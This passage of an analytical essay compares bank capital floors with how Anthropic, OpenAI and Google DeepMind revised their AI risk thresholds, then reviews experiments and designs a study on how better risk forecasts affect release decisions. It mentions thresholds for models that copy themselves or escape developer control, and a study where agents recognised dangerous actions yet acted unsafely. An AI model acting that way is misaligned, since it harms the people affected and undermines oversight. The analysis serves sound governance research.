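After the 2008 crisis, regulators added rules that limit how much a low risk estimate can reduce the capital a bank must hold. The *leverage ratio* requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, regardless of risk. The *output floor*, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, stops a bank's model-based total of risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights.

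The table shows how much a bank with €10 million of capital could lend under each rule if it made only the safest-looking loans in the German study. It treats all capital alike and uses the old standard requirement of €8 per €100.

| Rule | Capital per €100 of loans | Maximum lending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard weights | €8.00 | €125 million |
| The banks' own estimates | €1.90 | €526 million |
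| Own estimates with a 3% leverage ratio | €3.00 | €333 million |
| Own estimates with a 72.5% floor | €5.80 | €172 million |
| Actual default rates | €6.10 | €164 million |

The floor would have corrected almost all of the error for these loans, but it applies to a bank's total rather than to each loan. A bank with equal amounts in all four groups of the German study would need an average of €6.50 per €100 by its own estimates. That is above the floor of €5.80, so the floor would have no effect, even though actual default rates imply €9.40.

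The leverage ratio has a longer but mixed record. American commercial banks had to meet a version of it before 2008, and some still needed rescuing, partly because it left out much of what they held off their balance sheets. The newer version counts more of those holdings. It would have constrained a bank that grew as Barclays did, with assets rising rapidly and measured risk changing little.

The floor is too new to judge. The European Union began phasing it in at 50% in January 2025 and planned to reach 72.5% in 2030, while Britain postponed its own start to January 2027. US regulators proposed changes to capital requirements for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Columbia Law School's business-law blog.

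Both rules also restrict banks whose low estimates are correct. Suppose a bank lends only to companies whose true chance of default is 0.06%, and the floor raises its capital requirement from €1.90 to €5.80 per €100. Under the formula, companies with a 0.49% chance of default would require about the same €5.80. The bank could therefore replace its borrowers with ones eight times as likely to default, and charge them more interest, without needing more capital.

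## How AI companies' thresholds have changed as their estimates developed

AI companies set their own risk limits and can change them without outside approval, whereas a bank needs a supervisor's approval to use its own model to set its capital. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their limits since 2023. Over the same period, they learned much of what they know about testing for dangerous abilities. If better estimates lead companies to accept more risk, these three should have loosened their limits or narrowed their safety margins as their estimates improved.

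Four questions about each revision help to test whether better estimates led a company to accept more risk: whether the revision allowed more risk, whether estimates had improved first, what reason the company gave, and whether a rival's conduct mattered. Anthropic's record is the easiest to check because the company publishes old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes and reasons.

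### Anthropic's first limits, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards that a model needed once it had certain abilities. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release. As a safety margin, its tests had to give warning by the time a model had a sixth of the *effective compute* at which it would reach a dangerous level. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods.

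In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of what further training would do. It explained that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the margin should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, but thought the danger minimal because abilities were improving smoothly. Unlike the owners of nuclear plants, who gave up a margin because they could measure better, Anthropic gave one up because it could not measure well enough to set it.

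The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic had just finished a round three days late, and said the shorter schedule made its teams prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. If that is right, Anthropic loosened the rule to get better estimates, not because it already had them.

A third change in 2024 fits the argument about drivers more closely, because Anthropic relaxed a rule after studying a danger for longer and judging it to be smaller. The original policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which only prompts more testing and faster preparation. It had set the threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and it now believed that these abilities, at the level it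 had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards. But it gave no figure for the old estimate or the new one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new estimate was better or just lower. In the same revision, Anthropic also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but it applied the narrowed standard as a precaution because an ambiguous test result meant it could not rule out the need.

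### From limits to recommendations

Anthropic made the largest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which it adopted in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

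Anthropic's plans for itself can differ widely from its recommendations for developers in general. If a model could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of such a model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers.

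Anthropic put more ambitious aims in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to find ways to bypass its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence", and finished on 6 October 2026. The work probably made its models safer, but if Anthropic had missed the date, it would only have had to report the failure and could still have released its next model.

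Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

Anthropic's second reason concerned estimates. It could not say in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough, and it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had passed the threshold for automated research. Its tests may well have been better than in 2023, but the models had improved too, and the results were less conclusive.

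The rewrite also built on an earlier exception. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3.0 made this exception part of the main policy.

### What a Risk Report has to estimate

In exchange for the looser limits, Anthropic promised to disclose more information in a Risk Report, published every three to six months. For each threat, the report must present evidence of the models' abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and assess the absolute risk that remains. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

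The policy does not require Anthropic to state the risk as a number, and it sets no maximum. In the inequality r + m ≤ T, a Risk Report describes r, but nothing fixes T in advance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, normally decide whether the benefits are large enough.

Weighing risks against benefits resembles the rule p < B / L, except that B is the benefit to the world instead of the company's revenue. If a model is expected to bring twice the benefit of the last one and could do the same damage, its developer can accept twice the probability of disaster under the same policy. Each generation of AI models is more useful than the one before, so the threshold could rise steadily even if estimates didn't improve.

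The reports do restrain how Anthropic changes its safeguards. Once it has described them, it must either keep to the description or report how it departed from it, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. These requirements do more to protect existing safeguards than to limit the danger from a new model.

### Redefining the threshold for automated research

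Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research as its models have approached it. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that plausibly include automation. In February 2026 Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as fitting two years of earlier progress into one. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity need not double progress, because progress also depends on things such as computing power.

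In July Anthropic also ruled out the reading that the threshold is crossed when AI tools double the rate of progress compared with what it would be without them. Suppose AI has been advancing by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective compute each year. Without AI tools, this would now fall to threefold, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold growth make ninefold growth. Under the July wording, the company still has not crossed the threshold, because it would have to see or expect something like 81-fold growth in a year.

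In both revisions, Anthropic adopted the interpretation of the threshold that is harder to meet. It argues that the threshold should identify the start of runaway improvement, which steady progress does not indicate. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to avoid crossing its own threshold could have made the same changes.

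Anthropic soon concluded that it had met the threshold even under the narrower definition. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that in early November the company told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet the threshold, and that it had failed in the past to notice large accelerations in its research promptly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

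Before 2026, Anthropic's policies obliged it to stop if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. The current policy requires it to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. The first condition may seldom be met. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an essay in which chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

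Anthropic may tighten the policy again. It told prospective shareholders that it was considering a revision to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models. On 2 December it still listed the July version as current.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical for four kinds of danger. It could release a model only if the model rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing one only if it rated high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to High and Critical. Since then it has asked whether the safeguards on a High model sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Both versions take safeguards into account, so it is hard to say whether the newer test is looser.

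OpenAI made two other, clearer changes in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category under the framework and left it to other policies, so a model's skill at manipulating people no longer triggered the framework's safeguards. It also added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

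Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels", which are thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In February 2025 the company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them. It said that its own adoption might depend on what others did. It made the framework stricter in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

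By April 2025, all three companies had said in writing that they might relax their requirements if others did. They may have copied one another, or each may have feared the same thing.

| Change | Did it allow more risk? | Had estimates improved first? | Reason given | Rivals' part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic downgrades the self-copying threshold (2024) | Yes | Perhaps, but it published no figures | The ability is less dangerous than first assumed | None stated |
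| Anthropic drops the sixfold margin (2024) | Yes | No | Testing is too immature to set a margin | None stated |
| Google DeepMind makes some safeguards depend on others (2025) | Yes, if others do less | No sign of it | One company's precautions achieve little alone | Expected conduct |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals (2025) | A little, if used | No sign of it | The danger may change when others release | Expected conduct |
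| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security (2025) | Yes | It gave an argument, not a measurement | Few insiders could steal a model | None stated |
| Anthropic turns limits into recommendations (2026) | Yes | No, results had become less decisive | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Expected conduct |
| Anthropic narrows the automated-research threshold (2026) | Yes | No sign of it | The old wording missed the intended danger | None stated |

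Only the change to the self-copying threshold looks much like a company accepting more risk because its estimates had improved. The companies loosened most of the other rules because they expected competition, or because they could not estimate the risks well enough to keep the rules.

### Should a company count only the risk it adds?

The clauses about rivals depend on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what rivals' models already make possible. The case for counting only this added harm is strongest when attackers can easily switch to a rival's model. A company that withholds its own model to keep absolute risk low would then prevent few attacks, but would give up revenue, and perhaps the money and influence to make the industry safer.

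But every company can use this argument at once. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a severe attack, and each further model adds only 1 percentage point because most attackers need only one model. With five companies, the risk is 14%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would lower the risk by just 1 point. These reductions add up to 5 points, but if all five companies withdrew their models, the risk would fall by 14. More accurate estimates would not help, since each company's figure is already correct.

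The argument that one more model adds little risk is much weaker when each model could cause a disaster by itself, for example by escaping its developer's control. If five models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%. Withdrawing one model lowers it to 34%, so each company adds almost 7 percentage points. Anthropic's clause uses the same wording for this kind of danger as for the kind where one more model adds little.

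Anthropic has tried to limit how it uses the marginal risk argument. If the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on marginal risk to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the added risk is small. These conditions make its reasoning visible, but they don't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop.

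The argument also assumes that a company's actions don't affect what its rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that Anthropic influences its rivals for the better. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. If one company's release makes its rivals hurry, as in many models of races, the release adds more risk than a comparison with the rivals' existing systems would show.

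Companies can also promise to become stricter if their competitors do. Anthropic has committed to matching its competitors' safety if all those with highly capable models can make a strong case for their own safety. But if every company promises to be strict only once the others are, they can all keep their promises without any of them becoming strict.

### Findings that led to delay, and one that led to release

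The companies have also held models back. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was not sure the model was safe. This is how a cautious deployer responds to ambiguity. OpenAI had released ChatGPT by the time Claude came out in March 2023, so Anthropic may have ended the delay either because it knew more or because holding back had come to seem pointless.

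In a later episode, an estimate directly affected a release. According to a profile of Anthropic on Readwise, staff feared that a new model had reached ASL-3, which would have required stronger safeguards. Until those were ready, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it back. After almost a week of work, the team decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". The threshold had not changed, but better information led the company to release a model it would otherwise have restricted. This is the first of the three ways of accepting more risk, and if the new assessment was right, the threshold worked as intended.

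In 2026 the findings sometimes led companies to delay or restrict models instead. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. The pause over the filters is the clearest case at Anthropic of a bad finding stopping releases, and OpenAI's delay of Astra is similar.

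The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a separate decision, although some news reports treated the two as one. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next system. It wanted the six weeks, nearly half of a three-month lead, to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. The company said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

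Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern lay behind this delay, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Taken literally, this means Anthropic lowered the risk it would accept, or widened its safety margin, without a new estimate. But Amodei's view of the danger had changed that year. He cites the drastic acceleration of AI since about the summer as one of two things that had convinced him that companies must slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

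Other steps are smaller or still to come. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It also plans to propose a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei still rejects a general pause because he believes that companies can build AI safely, but he says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a kind of threshold, though he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

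### Why the dates do not settle the causes

Anthropic's delay of its next AI model, announced on 30 November 2026, shows how hard it is to explain even one decision. On 10 November, the company determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. On the 19th, it listed its shares after raising $81 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes other pressures that month. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, a coalition declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and there were unconfirmed rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

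Any of these could have contributed, and so could a sincere wish to be more careful. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security, which suggests that the delay was more than an announcement. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, possibly for unrelated reasons, but the rise makes it harder to treat the delay as purely a sacrifice. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, and at other times is forced to act by pressures that are not obvious.

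The longer record has the same problem, because between 2023 and 2026 the tests improved, the models became more capable, rivals caught up and revenues grew. All of these could affect a threshold, and only a handful of companies have records to compare. Each company's published reasons may be true, but it chose them knowing that regulators, customers and investors would read them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as claiming in its share prospectus that the business will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A company that believes this has a strong motive to loosen a limit on automated research, whatever its tests show.

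The public record probably also makes the companies look more cautious than they are. Companies usually announce delays, but a release that goes ahead on time because a test was reassuring looks like any other release. The week of testing that led one company to conclude its model had not reached ASL-3 became public only because a journalist was writing about the company.

Better estimates cannot explain why Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin, since the company said at the time that it could not make them, and they probably don't explain version 3.0 either. This counts against the claim that better estimates have been the main reason AI companies have loosened their limits. But it is weak evidence about what the companies would do with much better estimates, because none of the three has published a precise probability that one of its models will cause a catastrophe.

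## Experiments on decisions about AI, and the one that would answer the question

An experiment could isolate the effect of better risk estimates by giving deployers forecasts of harm that differ only in quality and recording which systems they release. The companies' records cannot isolate that effect. A limited search of research preprints found no such experiment on developers, managers or anyone else who deploys AI.

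*RiskLens* (2026) lists several tools that help developers imagine harms, including Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building. These tools describe or classify harms but don't forecast how often they will happen, so even a good trial of them would not show how people respond to a more accurate probability.

### A race with known risks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses the choices of 338 online volunteers, paired as rival companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in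 the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%.

Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no sign that the higher risk affected choices. They added the 10% group later. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the lower risk may not be the only reason its choices differed.

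The payoffs may explain why people responded so weakly. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A participant who also plays safe throughout will tie and earn 59 points. One unsafe round is enough to win outright, and even when the maximum risk is 90%, it carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so expected earnings rise to 99 points. With unsafe development in all nine rounds, expected earnings fall to 12 points. Some unsafe development therefore increased expected earnings at every level of risk.

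Participants had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risk is weaker. It comes mainly from rounds after both players had chosen safe development, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned to test either pattern.

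Unlike a deployer reading a forecast, these players knew the exact formula for the risk, so there was no estimate to improve, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, if a rise from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, a company in a close race might also respond little to a new estimate.

### Warnings for chatbot users

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that used a second AI model to check each answer for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. For the first week, the extension recorded the results without showing them. In the second week it displayed them, and it flagged about 44% of answers, mostly for minor problems.

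Users rated the chatbots' answers as slightly less reliable in the second week, at 3.87 on a five-point scale, down from 4.07. Their overall trust in chatbots barely changed, from 3.27 to 3.20. Thirty-eight of the 45 users said they had become more cautious but still found AI useful. Users questioned or corrected the chatbot after 10.8% of flagged answers, compared with 8.7% when the flags were hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant.

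Users also reported checking responses less themselves while the warnings were on. All five habits that the researchers asked about became less common, but the only significant drop was in looking for alternative viewpoints, which fell from 3.64 to 2.93. One user said the extension made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That trust may be misplaced, since the extension's method correctly judged whether a conversation contained a problem in only 75% of the cases the researchers had labelled themselves.

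The study had no comparison group, so users may have checked less in the second week because they were doing different things. Later, 26 users said that when they used chatbots without the extension, they checked answers more than they had before the study. Warnings like these do inform users about risk, but each concerns a single answer that the user has already received, while a deployer's forecast covers harm to thousands of people who have no say in the release.

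### What developers do with reassuring evidence

Developers are closer to the decision. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people at IBM who build AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. Each person ranked five risks to their own product and explained their ranking.

Most developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after launch and 11 the consequences of breaking regulations. Broader harms, such as lost jobs, got less attention. Twelve said that safeguards could make an agent less useful, and 15 described risks they saw as partly someone else's responsibility.

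Fourteen developers considered how robust their system was, and tended to rank a risk lower if they had evidence that the system could handle it. One worried less about agents making up tool calls because larger models no longer seemed to do it. Lowering a risk's rank in response to such evidence is sensible and does not require tolerating more harm.

Some developers also ranked a risk higher because people did not yet fully understand how to prevent it, much as the insurance underwriters charged more when a probability was uncertain. Learning more about such a risk might therefore lead developers to give it less attention, even if it proved as large as they had thought.

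Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had little to base an estimate on. One developer had a clear limit for an IT agent, believing it would do active harm if its performance fell below 80%. Another, who was building an agent for legal and compliance work, said there was almost no way to tell whether its answers were correct. Lee and colleagues did not give interviewees a forecast or record what the interviewees released. They also recruited only people who had already worked on reducing these risks, who may be more careful than most.

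### Language models in the deployer's role

Researchers can put a language model through thousands of release decisions, which they could never do with executives. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that asked 20 models how likely they would be to take a risky option in a business scenario, with and without a new rule that reduced the risk. GPT-4o, now long out of date, had an average score of 0.29, which is what a model would get if the rule raised its answer from 50% to 70%. But a model should go ahead more often when the risk is lower even if the most risk it will accept hasn't changed, so the test cannot show whether the rule made models accept more risk. The test also changed the protection against the risk rather than the information about it.

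*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) is a newer test that comes closer. It had four models decide whether to deploy AI systems in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. A model could inspect a safety report before deciding, sometimes for a fee, or deploy at once without it.

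Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points. If every problem caused a failure, the report would let the model avoid a 150-point loss, so it would be worth 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 points at 70%. A model that calculated this way should inspect much more often at 70%, at least when the report is expensive. But some of the possible problems were trivial, such as a labelling error in a document, and the models responded much more to severity than to probability. The model o3 inspected 15% of the time when the possible problem was negligible and 89% when it was serious.

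Models that inspected the report usually acted on it. When it revealed a problem that called for a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The fee for the report was a bigger obstacle. In a smaller set of scenarios, all four models always inspected the report when it was free, but a fee of 60 points cut this to between 18% and 72%, which limits how much a better estimate could influence their decisions.

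This test varied the likelihood of a problem but not the accuracy of the forecast, and the models' choices had no real consequences. A model's beliefs about a risk also may not predict how it acts. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents recognised dangerous actions more than 98% of the time when asked directly, but passed fewer than 26% of the tests in which they had to act. Those agents are older than today's, but the gap is a reason to record beliefs and decisions separately.

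Researchers also cannot assume that models respond as people do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports large differences among seven models that played an AI race. Giving the models correct arithmetic could change their later choices even though the rules stayed the same, so a model that seems to tolerate risk may have miscalculated.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could use simulated AI systems and set each one's true chance of causing an incident. All participants would decide whether to release the same systems. One group would see only a description of each system, a second would also see a rough forecast, and a third would see the description and an accurate forecast.

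For some systems, the two forecasts should have the same central figure and differ only in uncertainty. The rough forecast might be 4% with a range from 1% to 15%, and the accurate one 4% with a range from 3.5% to 4.5%. For other systems, the rough forecast should be too high or too low, so that the accurate one is good or bad news. Real forecasts could replace the invented ones later. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares one method of forecasting a model's behaviour with simpler baselines, and together these could supply forecasts of different quality.

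Participants would state their best guess of each system's risk and then decide whether to release it. Researchers could compare the decisions of people with the same belief, as in Green and Chen's study of risk scores. Suppose that, without a forecast, half of those who think a system has a 5% risk release it. If half of those with that belief also release it when they have an accurate forecast, any overall increase in releases comes from changed beliefs. If 70% release it, people have either left a smaller margin for error or raised the maximum risk they will accept.

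To tell these apart, researchers should also have every participant decide on a few systems after learning each one's exact risk. Participants need no margin for these systems, so their decisions reveal their threshold. The table shows what researchers would see in each case if accurate forecasts increased releases.

| Reason for more releases | Average best guess | Releases at the same best guess | Releases when the risk is known exactly |
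| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The systems look safer | Falls | No change | No change |
| Participants keep a thinner margin | No change | Rise | No change |
| Participants raise their threshold | No change | Rise | Rise |

Stating a guess may itself change the decision, so some participants should decide without stating one. People without a forecast may also guess carelessly, and their errors could make their threshold seem to differ from that of people with a forecast when it doesn't. Asking for some guesses twice would show how serious this problem is.

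Accurate forecasts could increase or reduce releases depending on the mix of systems, as in the earlier example of 100 systems. The experiment therefore needs some mixes with an average risk above participants' thresholds and some with an average risk below them.

If each participant makes one decision, an experiment needs about 390 people per group, or 1,170 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the release rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,570 per group. Asking each person for more decisions reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who is cautious about one system is probably cautious about the next. If any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, ten decisions give about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the experiment needs about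 145 people per group to detect the rise to 60%.

*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a margin or a measure of loss that favours approval. It recommends declaring the decision rule before reading the results. Researchers analysing an experiment have similar freedom, so they should preregister their analysis.

### Who should pay for an incident?

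Participants need something to gain from a release and something to lose. Suppose each starts with £5, earns 50p for releasing a system and loses £5 if it causes an incident, and the researchers pay out on one decision chosen at random. Releasing a system then makes money on average if its risk of an incident is below 10%, which gives the researchers a benchmark. A participant who raises the risk they accept from 6% to 9% after seeing accurate forecasts was being needlessly cautious before, whereas one who goes from 10% to 15% is now taking risks that lose money on average.

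In another version, half of each loss could fall on a stranger. A purely selfish participant would then accept risks of up to 20%, while one who counted everyone's losses equally would still stop at 10%. The researchers could see where people's thresholds fall between these figures, and whether accurate forecasts change those thresholds.

More accurate forecasts might make people more careful here. Tafveez describes experiments by Dana, Weber and Kuang, published in 2007, in which people used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices. An accurate forecast leaves less uncertainty to use as an excuse. However, people who want to release a system might prefer not to see the forecast, so the experiment should show it to some participants automatically and let others choose whether to open it.

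The race experiment is a reason to give some participants a rival as well. If accurate forecasts change decisions only when there is no rival, the result would apply to a hospital choosing software but perhaps not to a leading AI company.

### Volunteers and real deployers

Online volunteers are cheap to recruit, but they have no shareholders, lawyers or colleagues to persuade, and losing £5 is very different from causing a disaster. An experiment with them could show whether greater certainty alone makes people release more, but not how large the effect would be in a company where several committees see the forecast before anyone acts on it.

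People who choose AI systems for banks, hospitals and public agencies would be better participants, and there are far more of them than there are heads of AI companies. But a study with 50 professionals per group and ten decisions each could reliably detect a rise only if it were at least about 17 percentage points. The participants might also be more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

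A large organisation could run the experiment on its own decisions. If it had hundreds of minor AI tools awaiting approval, it could randomly give some review teams rough forecasts and others accurate ones, as Douglas County did when it gave risk scores to only some of its child-welfare teams. This would be reasonable only where mistakes would do little harm and could be reversed, because some teams would be denied the better forecast. That rules out the most powerful models, which only a handful of companies release anyway.

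## Rules that keep a threshold fixed while estimates improve

A company doesn't need to wait for that experiment to decide how its threshold may change. The simplest precaution is to fix the threshold now, so that better estimates can change which systems the company releases but not how much harm it will accept. But a company that sets its threshold while it knows little may set it wrongly.

Suppose a company chooses a 3% threshold because it expects each system to bring in $3 million and an incident to cost $100 million. If it later learns that incidents cost only $30 million, the threshold should be 10%. If it kept the 3% threshold, it would reject systems with a 5% risk, each worth an average of $1.5 million after incident costs. If incidents turn out to cost $300 million, the threshold should be 1%. A company that kept the 3% threshold would then release systems with a 2% risk and lose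 an average of $3 million on each.

Older industries have not agreed on how much risk to accept either. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of rules across industries and countries, in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Information is useful only if decisions respond to it, but decisions can respond while the threshold stays fixed. In the example of the 100 systems, perfect estimates led a deployer with a 3% threshold to release 50 systems instead of none, and a deployer with a 6% threshold to release 50 instead of all 100.

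### When is it right to move a threshold?

New evidence about benefits, or about how severe a harm would be, is a good reason to move a threshold. A more accurate estimate of the harm's probability is not a good reason, and neither is having a system ready for release whose estimated risk is slightly above the threshold.

When a system has just failed to meet a risk threshold, good reasons for changing the threshold are hard to tell from bad ones. The team will look hard for evidence that the system is more useful than anyone thought, and some of what it finds may be true. To separate good reasons from bad, Koessler and colleagues suggest distinguishing between defining a threshold and using one. They write that benefits should always count in defining a threshold, and they interpret other industries' advice to ignore benefits above the limit as applying to using one.

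A company can raise its threshold over time even if every review is unbiased, by choosing when to hold reviews and which results to accept. Suppose a review of a 3% threshold is equally likely to recommend any figure between 2% and 4%. If a company reviews its threshold every January and accepts the result, it will sometimes raise the threshold and sometimes lower it, but the threshold will average 3%. Another company orders a review only when a system has failed, and adopts the result only if it is higher than its current threshold. Its threshold will average 3.25% after one review and about 3.5% after three.

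A company should be free to change its threshold, but never as part of a release decision. It could review the threshold on fixed dates and apply any increase only to systems whose assessment has not yet begun. A decrease could apply at once, since the company should act without delay on evidence that incidents are worse than expected. These rules favour caution, so a company will sometimes lose money by holding back a system that the next review would have allowed.

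A fixed threshold is harder to apply in an emergency. During a wave of cyberattacks, for example, a company might have good reason to release a model that helps defenders repair their systems, even though its estimated risk is above the limit. Koessler and colleagues advise against treating a risk threshold as a strict rule while estimates are unreliable. They suggest that crossing it could instead oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The threshold can still stay fixed if the company asks for an exception for one system and the next system faces the old limit. But a company that gets an exception for every second release has in effect raised its threshold, so it should publish how many it has received.

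### How the US nuclear regulator caps increases in risk

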